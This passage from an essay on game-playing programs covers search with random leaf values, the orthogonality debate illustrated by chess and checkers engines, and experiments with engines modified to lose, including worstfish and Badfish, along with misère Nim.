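Chess seems to have high critical rates. In 40 to 50 percent of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed the result. That would put much of chess in the range where searching deeper can make play worse. But they counted any positive Stockfish score as a win and any negative one as a loss, and ignored draws. In a balanced position, a slightly inaccurate move can change the sign of the score although the game is still a draw, so the figure probably exaggerates how often a move changes the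 result. Many of the other bad moves lose a piece at once, and even a crude evaluation function detects that after a short search. Its errors therefore depend heavily on the position, whereas the simple model assumes they are independent of it. Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether Monte Carlo search shows pathology in real games.

### Random numbers at the leaves

Although a partly wrong evaluation function can make search harmful, search can improve play even when the evaluation is completely uninformative. Beal and Smith (1994) showed this in chess with a program that searched all moves to a fixed depth, gave each leaf a random number and applied minimax. At a depth of one ply the program played random moves, but at greater depths it played much better than that. Smith reprinted the paper with minor edits in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (2000).

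A program that searches can find checkmates, so it would beat a random player even if the numbers at the leaves made no difference. Beal and Smith therefore chose an opponent that searched to the same depth and recognised the same checkmates, but scored every other leaf as zero. Its moves usually all had the same value, so it picked one at random. Any advantage over this opponent had to come from the random numbers.

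They also tested whether random numbers help a program that has some chess knowledge. In these matches, both sides evaluated material. At each leaf, one side added a random number too small to outweigh any difference in material. The other side used a random number only to choose between moves with equal scores. In one version, the programs counted the pieces at each leaf. In the other, they first followed the captures, as in a quiescence search. The table shows the percentage score of the side with random numbers at its leaves.

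| Depth in plies | Random numbers only | Piece count plus random numbers | Piece count after captures plus random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 55.7 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 63.7 | 97.0 |

Matches at up to four plies had 1,000 games each, and those at five plies had 200 or 600. With random numbers only, the five-ply program won all 200 games. The drop from 82.2 to 63.7 percent in the middle column probably comes from counting pieces in the middle of an exchange, when the count depends heavily on who made the last capture. Beal and Smith stopped games after 200 moves and awarded them to the side with more material. Fewer than 5 percent of the games at two plies or more lasted that long, so this rule cannot explain the results.

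The program with random numbers was still very weak. In a 2010 forum thread, *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Daniel Shawul reported that his engine Scorpio, using random evaluations, scored only about 2 percent in 300 games against a simple chess program. He suspected that its few wins came from finding checkmates, and that scoring every leaf as zero would work just as well. Another programmer, Álvaro Begué, disagreed and proposed a match between the two methods. Beal and Smith had already played that match, and the program with random evaluations beat the one that scored every leaf as zero.

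### Why random values favour mobility

The explanation is that a player with more moves gets more chances at a high number. Draw n random numbers between 0 and 1. The largest is below x only if all of them are, which has probability xⁿ, so its expected value is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

The expected maximum is 0.5 for one random number between 0 and 1, 0.8 for four, and 0.95 for 19. If White is to move just above the leaves, a position with 19 legal moves will therefore usually get a higher value than one with four. If Black is to move, minimax takes the smallest number, which averages 1/(n + 1) when Black has n moves. The position is then worth 0.05 to White on average if Black has 19 moves, and 0.2 if Black has four. The search thus tends to give higher values to positions in which White has many moves and Black has few.

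We can calculate how strong this preference is for a two-ply search. Suppose one of White's moves leaves Black with m replies and another leaves n. Each of the m + n leaves is equally likely to have the lowest number. White chooses the first move if the lowest number is among the replies to the second, which has probability n/(m + n). With 10 replies against 30, White picks the more restrictive move 75 percent of the time. In a one-ply search, each move leads to a single leaf, so White is equally likely to choose any move, which is why the scores in the first row of the table are close to 50 percent.

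This helps in chess because players in good positions tend to have more mobility. A player who captures a rook also removes the moves it could have made. A check usually leaves the opponent with only a few legal replies. Hartmann studied grandmaster games and found a strong correlation between the number of moves a player had and the proportion of games won.

Levene and Fenner extended the explanation to deeper searches. For simplicity, they assumed that after a given first move, all positions at the same level have the same number of moves. Suppose White can play move A or move B, and at every later level A gives Black no more choices than B does and gives White no fewer. They proved that a search with random leaf values is then at least as likely to choose A as B, and more likely to choose A if the number of choices differs at any level.

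The theorem does not imply that deeper search always helps. A move may restrict the opponent for three plies and free them on the fourth. Levene and Fenner found that searching two plies deeper makes good moves more likely to be chosen if those moves keep a large enough advantage in mobility further down the tree, but not in every case. The theorem also does not cover many pairs of moves, because each move gives White more choice than the other at some levels and less at others.

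The theorem gives another reason why the board-splitting game is a poor model of chess. Every position before the end of that game offers the same number of moves. Mobility therefore doesn't differ between moves, and a search with random leaf values chooses each move with equal probability. Levene and Fenner suspect that this uniformity is one cause of pathology. They cite an earlier proof that pathology disappears in certain trees where the number of moves varies at random.

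### Knowledge in the rules

Beal and Smith's program had no chess knowledge apart from the rules, yet it favoured active positions, as a chess teacher would recommend. The rules determine how many moves each position has, and minimax turned those numbers into a preference. So a program can get some of its positional judgement from the shape of the tree, even when its evaluation function is uninformative. This makes it harder to divide credit between search and evaluation.

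Shannon's formula contains a term for mobility, but it counts legal moves only at the leaves. A search with random values responds to the number of choices at every level. In reply to a question in Kaindl and Beal (1994), *An Answer*, Beal hypothesized that this might make random values better than counting moves at the leaves in very deep searches, but he had not tested it.

Beal and Smith also suggested that random numbers could give a program the starting point it needs to learn a game when it has only the rules. The program would search with random leaf values, train an evaluation function to predict the values that minimax passed up the tree, and repeat the process with that function supplying the leaf values. It could then learn something about the opening and middle of a game long before its searches reached the end of one.

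The method depends on a connection between mobility and winning, which not every game has. In Go, the number of legal moves falls steadily as the board fills up and is about the same for both players. Beal therefore expected random numbers to fail there unless the program also counted captured stones. Smith acknowledges in the thesis that there are probably games in which having more moves is not an advantage. In a game where it was a disadvantage, the same search would tend to choose bad moves.

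## Three views of what a chess program's goal is

A programmer who wants a chess program to pursue something other than winning has to find the part to change. The payoff for a finished game is the obvious candidate, because it defines success. But the program also contains piece values, pawn penalties and much else that its developers chose to help it win. Someone who plays against the program sees only its moves.

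The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats goals as separable from the ability to pursue them, a view that best fits the payoff. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has criticised some classic arguments about AI risk, thinks goals and abilities usually develop together, so the goal may be spread over much of the code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats attributing a goal to a program as a way of predicting what it will do.

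### The goal as a replaceable part

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, but adopts and drops subgoals as it learns what works. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi for ever.

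Bostrom's main argument is that an agent can search intelligently for plans "in the service of any goal". He cites David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent intelligent enough to discover which goals are worth having would not necessarily adopt them. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, for instance because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its beliefs about which goals are worth having.

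Minimax fits this argument well. If a program can search every line to the end of the game, it needs no evaluation function, and its goal is a list of three numbers, the payoffs for a win, a draw and a loss. A programmer can replace those numbers and get a perfect player for the new payoffs without changing anything else.

Defenders of the thesis have used a similar idealisation. *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version of the thesis and takes AIXI as its theoretical case. AIXI is an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this, but the paper then argues that physically possible agents can also have nearly arbitrary goals.

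In *Friendly AI*, Tegmark (2017) suggests playing against a real chess engine to experience a machine's goals prevailing over one's own. He also imagines an AI still weak enough for people to replace the parts of its software and data that encode its goals, which assumes that such parts exist.

In a real chess program, the payoff has little effect for most of the game. In the opening, the search usually doesn't reach the end of the game, so no leaf gets its value from the payoff, and the program would choose the same move if checkmate were worth −1 instead of +1. Bostrom allows that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decisions. By that standard, it is doubtful that the payoff alone is the program's goal on the fifth move.

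A defender could reply that the evaluation function serves the payoff, as a subgoal serves a final goal. The developers chose the weights for that reason, but the reason is not in the code. If someone changes the payoff in a program with a hand-crafted evaluation, the weights stay the same, and the program continues to collect material even if doing so no longer improves the payoff.

### Goals and abilities that develop together

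Garfinkel argues against what he calls the *process orthogonality thesis*, the claim that the process of giving a system its capabilities is independent of the process of giving it its goals. He says that a system has the goal of doing X if it is sometimes useful to think of it as trying to do X. People develop a hand-written program through a series of edits. If the thesis were true, we could fairly cleanly separate the edits that affect what the program can do from those that affect what it tries to do, but Garfinkel thinks that many edits affect both.

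Adding more chips to Deep Blue made it better at whatever it was already doing. The bonus for a rook behind a pawn that might soon open the file is harder to classify as a change in skill or in goal, because it made Deep Blue stronger but also made it useful to describe the machine as trying to open files for its rooks.

An even better example is the checkers program that Samuel described in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. The program stored positions along with their scores. Two kings nearly always win against one, so in time it would have nearly all of these positions stored as wins. Every move would then lead to a win, and the program might wander without finishing the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking each score slightly every time the search passed it up one ply. The program then chose quick wins over slow ones, and slow losses over quick ones.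 The rules of checkers don't reward speed, so in one sense Samuel had changed the program's goal, but without the change it could fail to win a won game.

A questioner objected that Garfinkel's argument confuses final goals with subgoals, since Deep Blue's only final goal was to win at chess, and that stayed the same as the machine improved. Garfinkel answered that the distinction is fuzzy in practice, and that he doesn't think there is a definite answer to what all of his cat's goals are. This is more convincing for cats than for chess programs, where the payoff often has its own line of code. Even in chess programs the distinction can be unclear, as with the king's 200 points in Shannon's formula. The objection seems right about the payoff, but it doesn't refute Garfinkel's practical point, because Deep Blue's team spent most of the time before the rematch on an evaluation function that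 made sense only for a machine trying to win.

Garfinkel allows that goals and capabilities may sometimes be separable. He would not be surprised if someone could put a minus sign somewhere in Deep Blue's code and get a system that appears to be trying to lose. He guesses that this system would be worse at losing than Deep Blue was at winning, but perhaps still pretty capable.

There are at least two reasons to expect some loss of skill. First, the negative of a good evaluation function may be a bad evaluation function for the opposite goal. Suppose it is Black's move, and Black can either give checkmate or force White to give it. In ordinary chess, this position is worth −1 to White because Black gives checkmate. If both players are trying to lose, it is still worth −1 to White because Black forces White to give checkmate. Negating even a perfect evaluation for ordinary chess would give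 +1. In general, if V(u) is the minimax value of a position with payoffs u, the correct value for the opposite goal is V(−u), but negating the evaluation gives −V(u). The two can differ because the opponent's choices change along with the payoffs.

The other reason is move ordering. For a program playing to lose, the captures that chess programs try first are often bad moves, so the program would not search as deep in the same time.

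How much this matters depends on the opponent. An opponent who is trying to win will help a program that is trying to lose, so the program may succeed even if it is not good at losing.

### Samuel's fixed term

Samuel's checkers program could learn most of its evaluation function, a weighted sum that included 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. The program chose which terms to use, how much weight to give each one, and whether it counted for or against a position. A separate term measured the program's advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel fixed this term himself, and the learning procedure could not change it.

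To learn, the program saved its score for the current position and, at its next move, compared it with the score from the new search. If the later score was higher, the earlier one was presumably too low, so the terms that had raised it should have more weight. The program tracked how well the sign of each term matched the sign of the difference between the two scores. If the signs tended to be opposite, the program reversed the term's sign.

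This procedure needs at least one fixed term, because a program that could change every term could make its scores agree by giving every position the same score. The fixed piece term prevents this and gives the other terms something to predict. According to Samuel, the program started with the rules, "a sense of direction", and an incomplete and redundant list of terms whose signs and weights were unknown.

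Samuel also considered what would happen if the piece term had the opposite sign. He wrote that the program would play *give-away checkers*, in which each player tries to lose their own pieces, and that learning could only make it better at that game. The passage does not describe any games played this way. He concluded that the experimenter has to fix the sign because it is, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

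This is weaker support for treating the goal as a replaceable part than it looks. Samuel would have had to change only one sign, but that would reverse the piece term, which isn't the payoff. He described the goal of checkers as leaving the opponent without a legal move, and the number of pieces as an intermediate goal. His program checked for the end of the game outside the formula. If someone reversed only the piece term, this check would still treat running out of moves as a loss. The program would give away its pieces until the search reached the end of the game, and then it would try to avoid running out of moves, which is how a player wins at give-away checkers. To give the program a consistent new goal, the programmer would have to change both the piece term and the end-of-game check.

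The learned terms also support Garfinkel's view. The piece term shaped their weights during training, so a program trained for ordinary checkers would have the wrong weights right after the sign change. Unlike Deep Blue with a minus sign, Samuel's program could correct them by playing more games. Terms useful in both versions of the game could keep their signs while others changed. Samuel reported that the program learned to play better than the person who wrote it after 8 to 10 hours of machine play. Retraining it for give-away checkers might have taken about as long, though this is a guess.

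### Goals as a way of predicting moves

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways a player can predict a chess computer's next move. The player can trace the physical processes in the machine (the *physical stance*), follow the instructions in its program (the *design stance*), or assume that the computer has certain goals and information and work out what it would be most rational for it to do (the *intentional stance*). By 1971 the best programs had already become too complicated for even their own designers to use the first two methods, so the intentional stance is often the only one that works.

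Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer really has desires. A player predicting the computer's moves does the same calculation and gets the same prediction whether they call these desires or "goal-specifications". Dennett lists winning pieces and defence among a chess computer's goals, along with checkmate, so he does not use "goal" only for the payoff.

*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) discusses an example from Dennett in which the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to an opponent, who can usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet Dennett writes that no part of the program explicitly represents anything like "I should get my queen out early".

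Shannon's formula can produce this behaviour. Suppose each side has moved its king's pawn two squares and the program, playing White, looks one ply ahead. If it moves the queen to h5, White has 39 legal moves, counted as if it were White's turn again, and Black has 26. With material and pawns level, the score is 0.1 × (39 − 26) = +1.3. The more usual knight move to f3 leaves White with 27 moves and Black with 29, for a score of −0.2. The queen move scores highest, so the program plays it. The formula assigns the queen a value but has no rule for when to move it. The early attack comes from the mobility term, and a programmer would have to know that to stop it.

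Cummins describes several other ways a program could come to play like this. In one, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to the others only if it finds no good enough move. If its standard for a good move rewards aggression, few early moves will pass, and the program will get to the queen too soon. In another, the program uses poor tactics to fight for the centre, and good opponents exploit them so that it can protect its knights only by moving its queen. In that case, Cummins says, getting the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

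Cummins objects to treating all of these as the program thinking that it should move its queen. He would object even if the program contained a direct instruction to move the queen. A program that merely executes a rule does not use the rule as a premise in reasoning or test it against evidence. Cummins compares such a program to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled without believing that it should.

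Dennett could accept most of this, because he claims only that the description helps an opponent make predictions. But the differences matter when conditions change. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" fits both programs until they face weak opponents who never attack the centre. Then the program with poor tactics might leave its queen at home, while the one with the mobility term would still bring it out. Dennett recommends the intentional stance to the computer's opponent and the design stance to someone who wants to redesign it. Changing a program's objective is a redesign, so it requires looking at the code.

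### What is possible and what is cheap

Much of the apparent disagreement between Bostrom and Garfinkel comes from confusing two claims. The first is that a program could be as good at losing as Deep Blue was at winning. The second is that a small change could turn Deep Blue into such a program.

Bostrom defends a claim of the first kind. In a footnote, he points out that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. *General Purpose Intelligence* goes further, arguing that if people can build AI at the human level, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. But building a system for a new goal is different from converting an existing one. Garfinkel's argument is about how developers make systems, and it could be right even if every combination of goal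 and ability is possible.

Evidence for one claim may therefore be of little use in judging the other. If a team spent years writing and tuning 8,000 features for a losing program and succeeded, this would show that a program can be skilled at losing, but not that Deep Blue was easy to convert into one. If adding a single minus sign to Deep Blue's evaluation function produced a program that was bad at losing, this would be evidence against easy conversion, though a skilled losing program could still be possible.

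How hard it is to change a program's goal also depends on where its strength comes from. The code that generates legal moves and the basic search procedure work for any payoff, but the evaluation function and move ordering may need to change completely. A programmer often cannot work out the new evaluation just by looking at the new payoff, as the failure of disc counting in Othello shows. The dispute over what makes programs strong therefore matters here, because the more a program relies on search, the easier it should be to give it a new objective.

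### What to expect from a changed objective

Suppose a chess program keeps its payoffs separate from its evaluation function, and a programmer reverses one or both. The table shows what the program should do in the opening, when no checkmate is within reach, and later, when it can give checkmate in one move.

| What the programmer reverses | In the opening | With checkmate available |
|---|---|---|
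| Nothing | Tries to win material | Gives checkmate |
| Payoff only | Tries to win material | Avoids giving checkmate |
| Evaluation only | Gives material away | Gives checkmate |
| Both | Gives material away | Avoids giving checkmate |

Bostrom's thesis predicts only that some equally capable program for the new objective is possible, so a bad result in any of these rows would not refute it. A stronger view is that the goal is a replaceable part of this program. That view predicts that reversing both will produce a program about as good at losing as the original was at winning, and that reversing the payoff alone will be enough whenever the search reaches the end of the game.

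Garfinkel's view predicts that the program with both reversed will recognisably try to lose but will be worse at losing than it was at winning. To make it equally skilled, its developers would have to rework the evaluation function, not just change its sign. If one small edit made the program lose as skilfully as it used to win, against opponents who were also trying to lose, that would be strong evidence against his view.

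On Dennett's view, the change has given the program a new goal if people can now predict its moves better by assuming that it is trying to lose. This can be a matter of degree, and for the two programs with only one part reversed, the answer may change during the game. In the opening, the program with a reversed evaluation function could be described equally well as trying to lose or as trying to win while wrongly believing that giving away pieces will help. An opponent can test which description predicts its moves better by allowing a checkmate in one move and seeing whether the program plays it.

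## What happens when a chess program is made to lose

Several programmers have turned strong chess engines into losing ones, mostly for fun. They usually have the engine play the move it ranks last. Such programs lose nearly every game to opponents who try to win. They lose less reliably to opponents who also want to lose, partly because playing the lowest-ranked move is not the same as pursuing the opposite goal.

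### Three ways to reverse a program

The simplest change leaves the search alone and has the program play its lowest-ranked legal move instead of its highest. A more thorough change negates both the payoffs and the evaluation function, so that minimax uses reversed values throughout the tree. A third option is to reverse only the payoffs. The programmer then has to work out which unfinished positions are promising for a player who wants to lose, and revise the evaluation function to match.

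A small tree shows how the first two differ. The program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The scores are from the program's side, so a high score means the program is winning.

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −5 | −5 | +3 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An ordinary program values each move at the lowest score the opponent can choose, so A is worth −5, B is worth −1, and the program plays B. Under the worst-move rule, the program compares the same values and plays A. If the programmer reverses every sign, the leaves after A become −3 and +5, and those after B become −1 and +1. The minimums are −3 and −1, so the fully reversed program plays B, the same move as the ordinary one.

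The better move for losing depends on the opponent. An opponent who wants to win will answer A with the reply worth −5, but can only bring the score down to −1 after B, so A is better. An opponent who also wants to lose will answer A with the reply worth +3, which leaves the program closer to winning than any reply to B would, so B is better.

The worst-move rule has another fault that appears only in longer lines. Suppose a third move, C, allows a single reply, after which the program can choose between +6 and −9. An ordinary search assumes that the program will take the +6, so it ranks C first and the worst-move rule avoids it. But a program trying to lose would take the −9 on its next turn, so C is its best move, whatever the opponent wants.

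The next table shows which scores each method assumes the players will choose. The scores keep their original signs. The last row is a search designed to lose to an opponent who is trying to win.

| Method | Program's first move | Opponent's replies | Program's later moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Highest | Lowest | Highest |
| Worst-move rule | Lowest | Lowest | Highest |
| All signs reversed | Lowest | Highest | Lowest |
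| Losing to a willing winner | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |

Only the worst-move rule is inconsistent about the program's own aim. It selects the current move in order to lose, but scores that move as if the program will play to win from its next move on.

The last two rows correspond to two traditional kinds of chess problem. In a *selfmate*, White has to force Black to give checkmate. In a *helpmate*, the two sides work together to reach checkmate. A program that loses to an opponent willing to win has solved something like a helpmate, which is much easier than a selfmate.

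### Worstfish and the random mover

The best-documented losing program is "worstfish", which Tom Murphy VII describes in *Elo World, a framework for benchmarking weak chess engines*. The paper appeared in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK (2019), a conference for joke research. When Rémi Coulom (2019) posted it on a forum for chess programmers, forum member Daniel Shawul couldn't decide whether Murphy was serious. Another member replied that the conference was a joke but that Murphy had really run the experiments. Murphy has published his code.

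Murphy wanted to rate very weak players. In normal tournaments they lose every game, so their ratings keep falling and never measure how weak they are. He set up a tournament with more than 50 computer players, including regular engines, players that follow a single simple rule, and one that picks its moves at random. Players could not resign or claim a draw. To fill the range of playing strength between the engines and the rest, he added versions of Stockfish that each replaced a fixed share of their moves with random ones, from one in 1,024 up to 63 in 64.

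Every player started with a rating of 1000. Murphy sampled the same number of games, more than 400, for each pair of players and put them in random order. He went through the games 20 times, making smaller adjustments to the ratings each time. He then repeated the calculation to get 19 results and took the median for each player. The middle half of each player's results lay within 1 to 2 percent of that median.

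Worstfish uses the worst-move rule. For each legal move, it has Stockfish, at its lowest difficulty setting, evaluate the resulting position from the opponent's side. It then plays the move that leaves the opponent best off. These are some of the ratings:

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| stockfish1m | Stockfish with a budget of a million positions | 2644 |
| stockfish0 | Stockfish at its lowest difficulty | 1336 |
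| random_move | At random | 439 |
| no_i_insist | Tries to force the opponent to take its pieces | 378 |
| generous | Offers as much material as it can | 343 |
| pacifist | Avoids checkmates, checks and captures | 287 |
| worstfish | Plays Stockfish's lowest-ranked move | 189 |

Worstfish came last, 250 points below the random mover. By the Elo formula, it should score about 19 percent against that player. Most of that score probably comes from draws, because Murphy reports that the players at the bottom almost never win, even against each other.

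The low rating confirms that worstfish loses more than random play does, but it is weaker evidence that worstfish is skilled at losing. A random mover already loses nearly every game to a competent opponent, so a program that loses on purpose can hardly lose more often against one. The pacifist does no search and evaluates only piece values, yet its rating is within 100 points of worstfish's.

The size of the gap also means less than it would between normal players. In a separate forum discussion, *Standard candles*, sje proposed rating a random mover with a similar ladder of weakened programs. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, replied that when he had once tried to measure the weakest engines in a tournament, their ratings came out below zero, and he suspected that even these were too high. He thought the standard rating models were not valid for such engines, partly because their stronger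 opponents were so buggy that they often froze or played illegal moves before finishing the game. Murphy excluded forfeits, but he also found that ratings shifted when he added players to the tournament. His table is therefore better evidence of the order of the weakest players than of the rating gaps between them.

Murphy pointed out that worstfish's search follows the wrong logic, because it assumes strong moves from the opponent and strong later moves from itself. This led to one of its rare wins, as Black against "suicide_king", which moves its king as close as possible to the enemy king and otherwise plays at random. After 36 moves, White could have given checkmate at once by taking a pawn with its queen. Stockfish would have rated the position as lost for Black, which is presumably why worstfish went into it. But White happened to capture on d7 with its queen instead, and Black's only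 legal reply was to take the queen with a bishop, which was checkmate.

This is the choice between A and B with higher stakes. Worstfish played a move that allowed both a very bad reply and a very good one, and its search assumed White would choose the bad one. A fully reversed search would have considered that White might force Worstfish to win.

### Worst-move engines against unwilling opponents

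Hobbyists have built other engines like worstfish. The evidence from each is a few games, but some of the opponents were also trying to lose.

ecrucru (2018), in *Worse Chess*, published an adapter that makes an engine play a move from far down its own list. In the sample games, Stockfish at its normal strength checkmated the adapted Stockfish in nine moves, and a weak engine called Toledo NanoChess did it in 12. In two further games both sides used the adapter, and both ended with one side giving checkmate although it had other legal moves. That probably points to a fault in the adapter, since an engine should rank checkmate first and a worst-move rule should then choose it last.

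NikiTricky2's *Blunderbot* plays the worst move according to Stockfish 15.1. It lost to Martin, a weak bot on Chess.com, in 28 moves. When it played itself, the game lasted 218 moves and ended in stalemate. Chess.com's automatic review counted 81 missed wins in that game. A missed win is a success for a program built to lose, but neither side managed to make the other win.

The website Lichess hosts a public bot based on Murphy's idea. According to its profile, "the challenge is trying to lose to me". In one game the bot, playing White, began with g4 and f3, which allows the fastest checkmate in chess. Its opponent moved the queen to g5 instead of giving mate on h4, and on the next move put it on e3, where a pawn could take it. The opponent was evidently trying to lose, but checkmated the bot after 65 moves. In another Lichess game, an anonymous player offered the bot a queen on the third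 move. The bot declined it, and the game ended in stalemate after 116 moves.

So a worst-move engine can sometimes get an unwilling person to win. But the bot's opponent in the first game was rated 1223 and may have missed a way to avoid winning.

### Why a losing program needs material

Madeleine Birchfield's *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess* (2021) drew attention to Badfish, a modified version of Stockfish. The discussion that followed on the TalkChess forum consists of opinions, recollections and a single test game, but it includes a good argument that most losing programs go wrong from the first move.

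Graham Laight doubted that anyone could force a loss in chess against an opponent who refused to win. Another member pointed to selfmate problems as counterexamples. These show that a player can force a loss from some positions, but composers set up those positions to make it possible, and a player has to reach one from the normal starting position.

Uri Blass, another regular on the forum, explained how to lose to Badfish. The player should begin with good moves and win most of the opponent's pieces, leaving it with a king and about two pawns. The player, who still has many pieces, can then take away the opponent's choices until its only legal move is checkmate. Blass had seen a game in which both sides were supposed to be trying to lose, but neither had played this way. He was sure that anyone who did could easily lose every game to Badfish.

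Muller agreed. He said that a program playing to lose should at first use almost the same evaluation as one playing to win, because a player needs a large material advantage to force the opponent to do anything, including win. He called it a common misconception that playing for the opposite goal requires negating the evaluation.

The results from *Elo World* fit this argument. Its player no_i_insist tries hard to make opponents take its pieces, but Murphy reports that it often draws because it exchanges everything off. A player that gives its pieces away can no longer force the opponent to do anything. Taking all of the opponent's pieces doesn't work either, since a lone king can't give checkmate.

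Blass demonstrated his method against a program that played random moves. By move 19 he had captured everything except Black's king and four pawns. Ten moves later he put a rook where Black's only legal move was to take it with a pawn. That gave Black two pawns on neighbouring files, and Blass captured the other two. He also promoted a pawn to a second queen.

He then gave up most of his pieces to bring Black's pawns and king towards his own king. In the final position he still had a queen, a knight and four pawns against two pawns. His queen and knight controlled every square the Black king could move to, and his own king blocked one of Black's pawns. Black's only legal move was to advance the other pawn, which gave checkmate on move 65.

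A member, CMCanavessi, objected that a random mover is easy to manipulate, and that an engine programmed to lose would not fall into such traps. He suggested trying the same thing against "Andworst". As he remembered it, the developer of the engine Andscacs had made this program by inverting its evaluation, and it lost so reliably that he couldn't even draw against it.

The objection is partly right, because the rook capture on move 29 and the final checkmate were forced. In between, Black made choices that helped Blass. On move 55 it took his last rook with a pawn when it could have moved its king, and that pawn later helped trap Blass's king. A resisting opponent would have moved its king if that made it harder to force a win.

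An engine with an inverted evaluation would make the first part of Blass's plan even easier, because it gives its pieces away. It would resist only in the second part, when it had few pieces left. Neither side in the discussion reported a game that tested this, so the claim that Badfish would be an easy opponent is still an informed prediction. Another member, MikeB, thought the program was all right at not winning but "not good at forcing you to win".

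If Blass and Muller are right, the third kind of change would work best. A program with only its payoffs reversed would play the opening sensibly, since its evaluation still rewards winning material, but it would later capture the last enemy pawns and reach a draw. A programmer could fix this by penalizing the capture of either of the opponent's last two pawns, for example by subtracting 20 points instead of adding one. The program would also need terms for restricting the enemy king without causing stalemate, which would probably take more work. The search could handle the final moves, since a forced selfmate within its reach is a payoff at the end of a line.

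Developers have already built Othello programs that try to lose. *This AI is a perpetual loser at Othello, and players love it*, by Natsuki Edogawa, describes a program by Takuma Yoshida, who had it practise a million times and counted finishing with fewer discs as a success. Within about four months of its release, it had lost 1.29 million games and won about 4,000, or 0.3 percent. Yoshida trained the program to lose instead of reversing the evaluations of an existing one. *Egaroucen* (2021) adapts a program that had won a contest for strong Othello players, making it try to reduce its discs. Its developer calls it the weakest in the world.

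These records don't show how often opponents tried to lose. Othello should give a losing program more control than chess does, because a player must capture whenever a legal move exists. A program that limits its opponent's choices can make them take discs they don't want. Mobility is therefore useful whether a program is trying to win or lose, much as material is in chess.

### The same pattern in Nim

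Muller compared chess with Nim, where we can check his point exactly. Two players take turns removing any number of matches from one pile. Whoever takes the last match wins in *normal play* and loses in *misère play*. The lecture notes *Misère Games and Misère Quotients* date the study of misère games to 1902, when Charles Bouton published his solution to Nim.

Suppose the piles contain 3, 4 and 5 matches. In binary these are 011, 100 and 101, and the middle column has a single 1. The only winning move in normal play is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of ones in every column.

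This is also the only winning move in misère play. If the opponent then reduces the 5 to 3, the player reduces the 4 to 2, leaving 1, 2 and 3. This again is right under both rules. Suppose the opponent now reduces the 2 to 1, so that the piles are 1, 1 and 3. Here the two versions differ for the first time:

- In normal play, the player removes the whole pile of 3. The opponent takes one of the two remaining matches, and the player takes the last one and wins.
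- In misère play, the player reduces the 3 to 1. There are now three piles of one match each, so the opponent has to take the last one and loses.

The same player can always choose between these endings. Call a pile large if it has more than one match. A position with exactly one large pile can't have an even number of ones in every column, because the large pile has a 1 in a column where the other piles have only zeros. So a player who leaves every column even never leaves exactly one large pile.

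Each move can reduce the number of large piles by at most one, so the opponent can't go from two large piles to none and must eventually leave exactly one. The player then reduces that pile to one match or to nothing, whichever leaves an even number of matches in normal play or an odd number in misère play.

Suppose a Nim program has a perfect evaluation function for normal play. It scores heaps of 1, 4 and 5 as lost for the player to move, so from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 it correctly moves to that position. If a programmer negates the evaluation for misère play, the program scores the same position as won for the player to move. The position is still lost under misère rules, so the program avoids the only winning move on its first turn.

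If the programmer reverses only the payoffs and leaves the evaluation unchanged, the program keeps playing correctly until one large pile remains. From piles of 1, 1 and 3, a search of five plies reaches the end of every line, because there are only five matches. The program can then choose its move using the new payoffs alone.

Nim is unusually easy, though. Thane Plambeck explains in *Advances in Losing* that Bouton's result led several writers to assume that misère versions of similar games would also need only a small adjustment. In Dawson's Chess, one of these games, a player knocks down a skittle in a row together with its immediate neighbours. Richard Guy and Cedric Smith published an analysis of normal play in 1956, but nobody had found a complete analysis of misère play when Plambeck wrote his survey, following a 2005 lecture.

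Kayles, another game with skittles, has a similar history. An amateur, William Sibert, eventually solved the misère version using completely different methods from those specialists had tried. So the strategies for winning and losing need not be similar for most of a game. They have been proved to be similar in Nim. Muller's argument about material suggests the same for chess, and is plausible but much less exact.

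### How far Garfinkel's guess holds

Garfinkel expected that a minus sign could turn Deep Blue into a recognisable loser, less skilled than the original but perhaps still "pretty capable". The claim that it would be a recognisable loser looks right, because the play of Worstfish, Blunderbot and the bot on Lichess is easiest to predict by assuming that their goal is to lose. A programmer can get this behaviour with very little work.

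The skill of programs made to lose is harder to judge, because an opponent who tries to win helps them lose. Kasparov tried to stop Deep Blue from winning, so the comparable test for a program made to lose is an opponent who tries to stop it from losing.

On that test, the evidence for "pretty capable" is poor. The worst-move programs avoid winning quite well, but their games against opponents that don't want to win either often end in draws, and *Elo World* contains a group of weak players that mostly drew with each other. Strong engines regularly beat opponents who resist. So the gap between skill at winning and skill at losing appears larger than Garfinkel's wording suggests, at least for the crudest change. Nobody in these sources tested a full reversal of a strong engine against a competent opponent who was also trying to lose. A reversed engine might do better because its search would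 account for the opponent's resistance.

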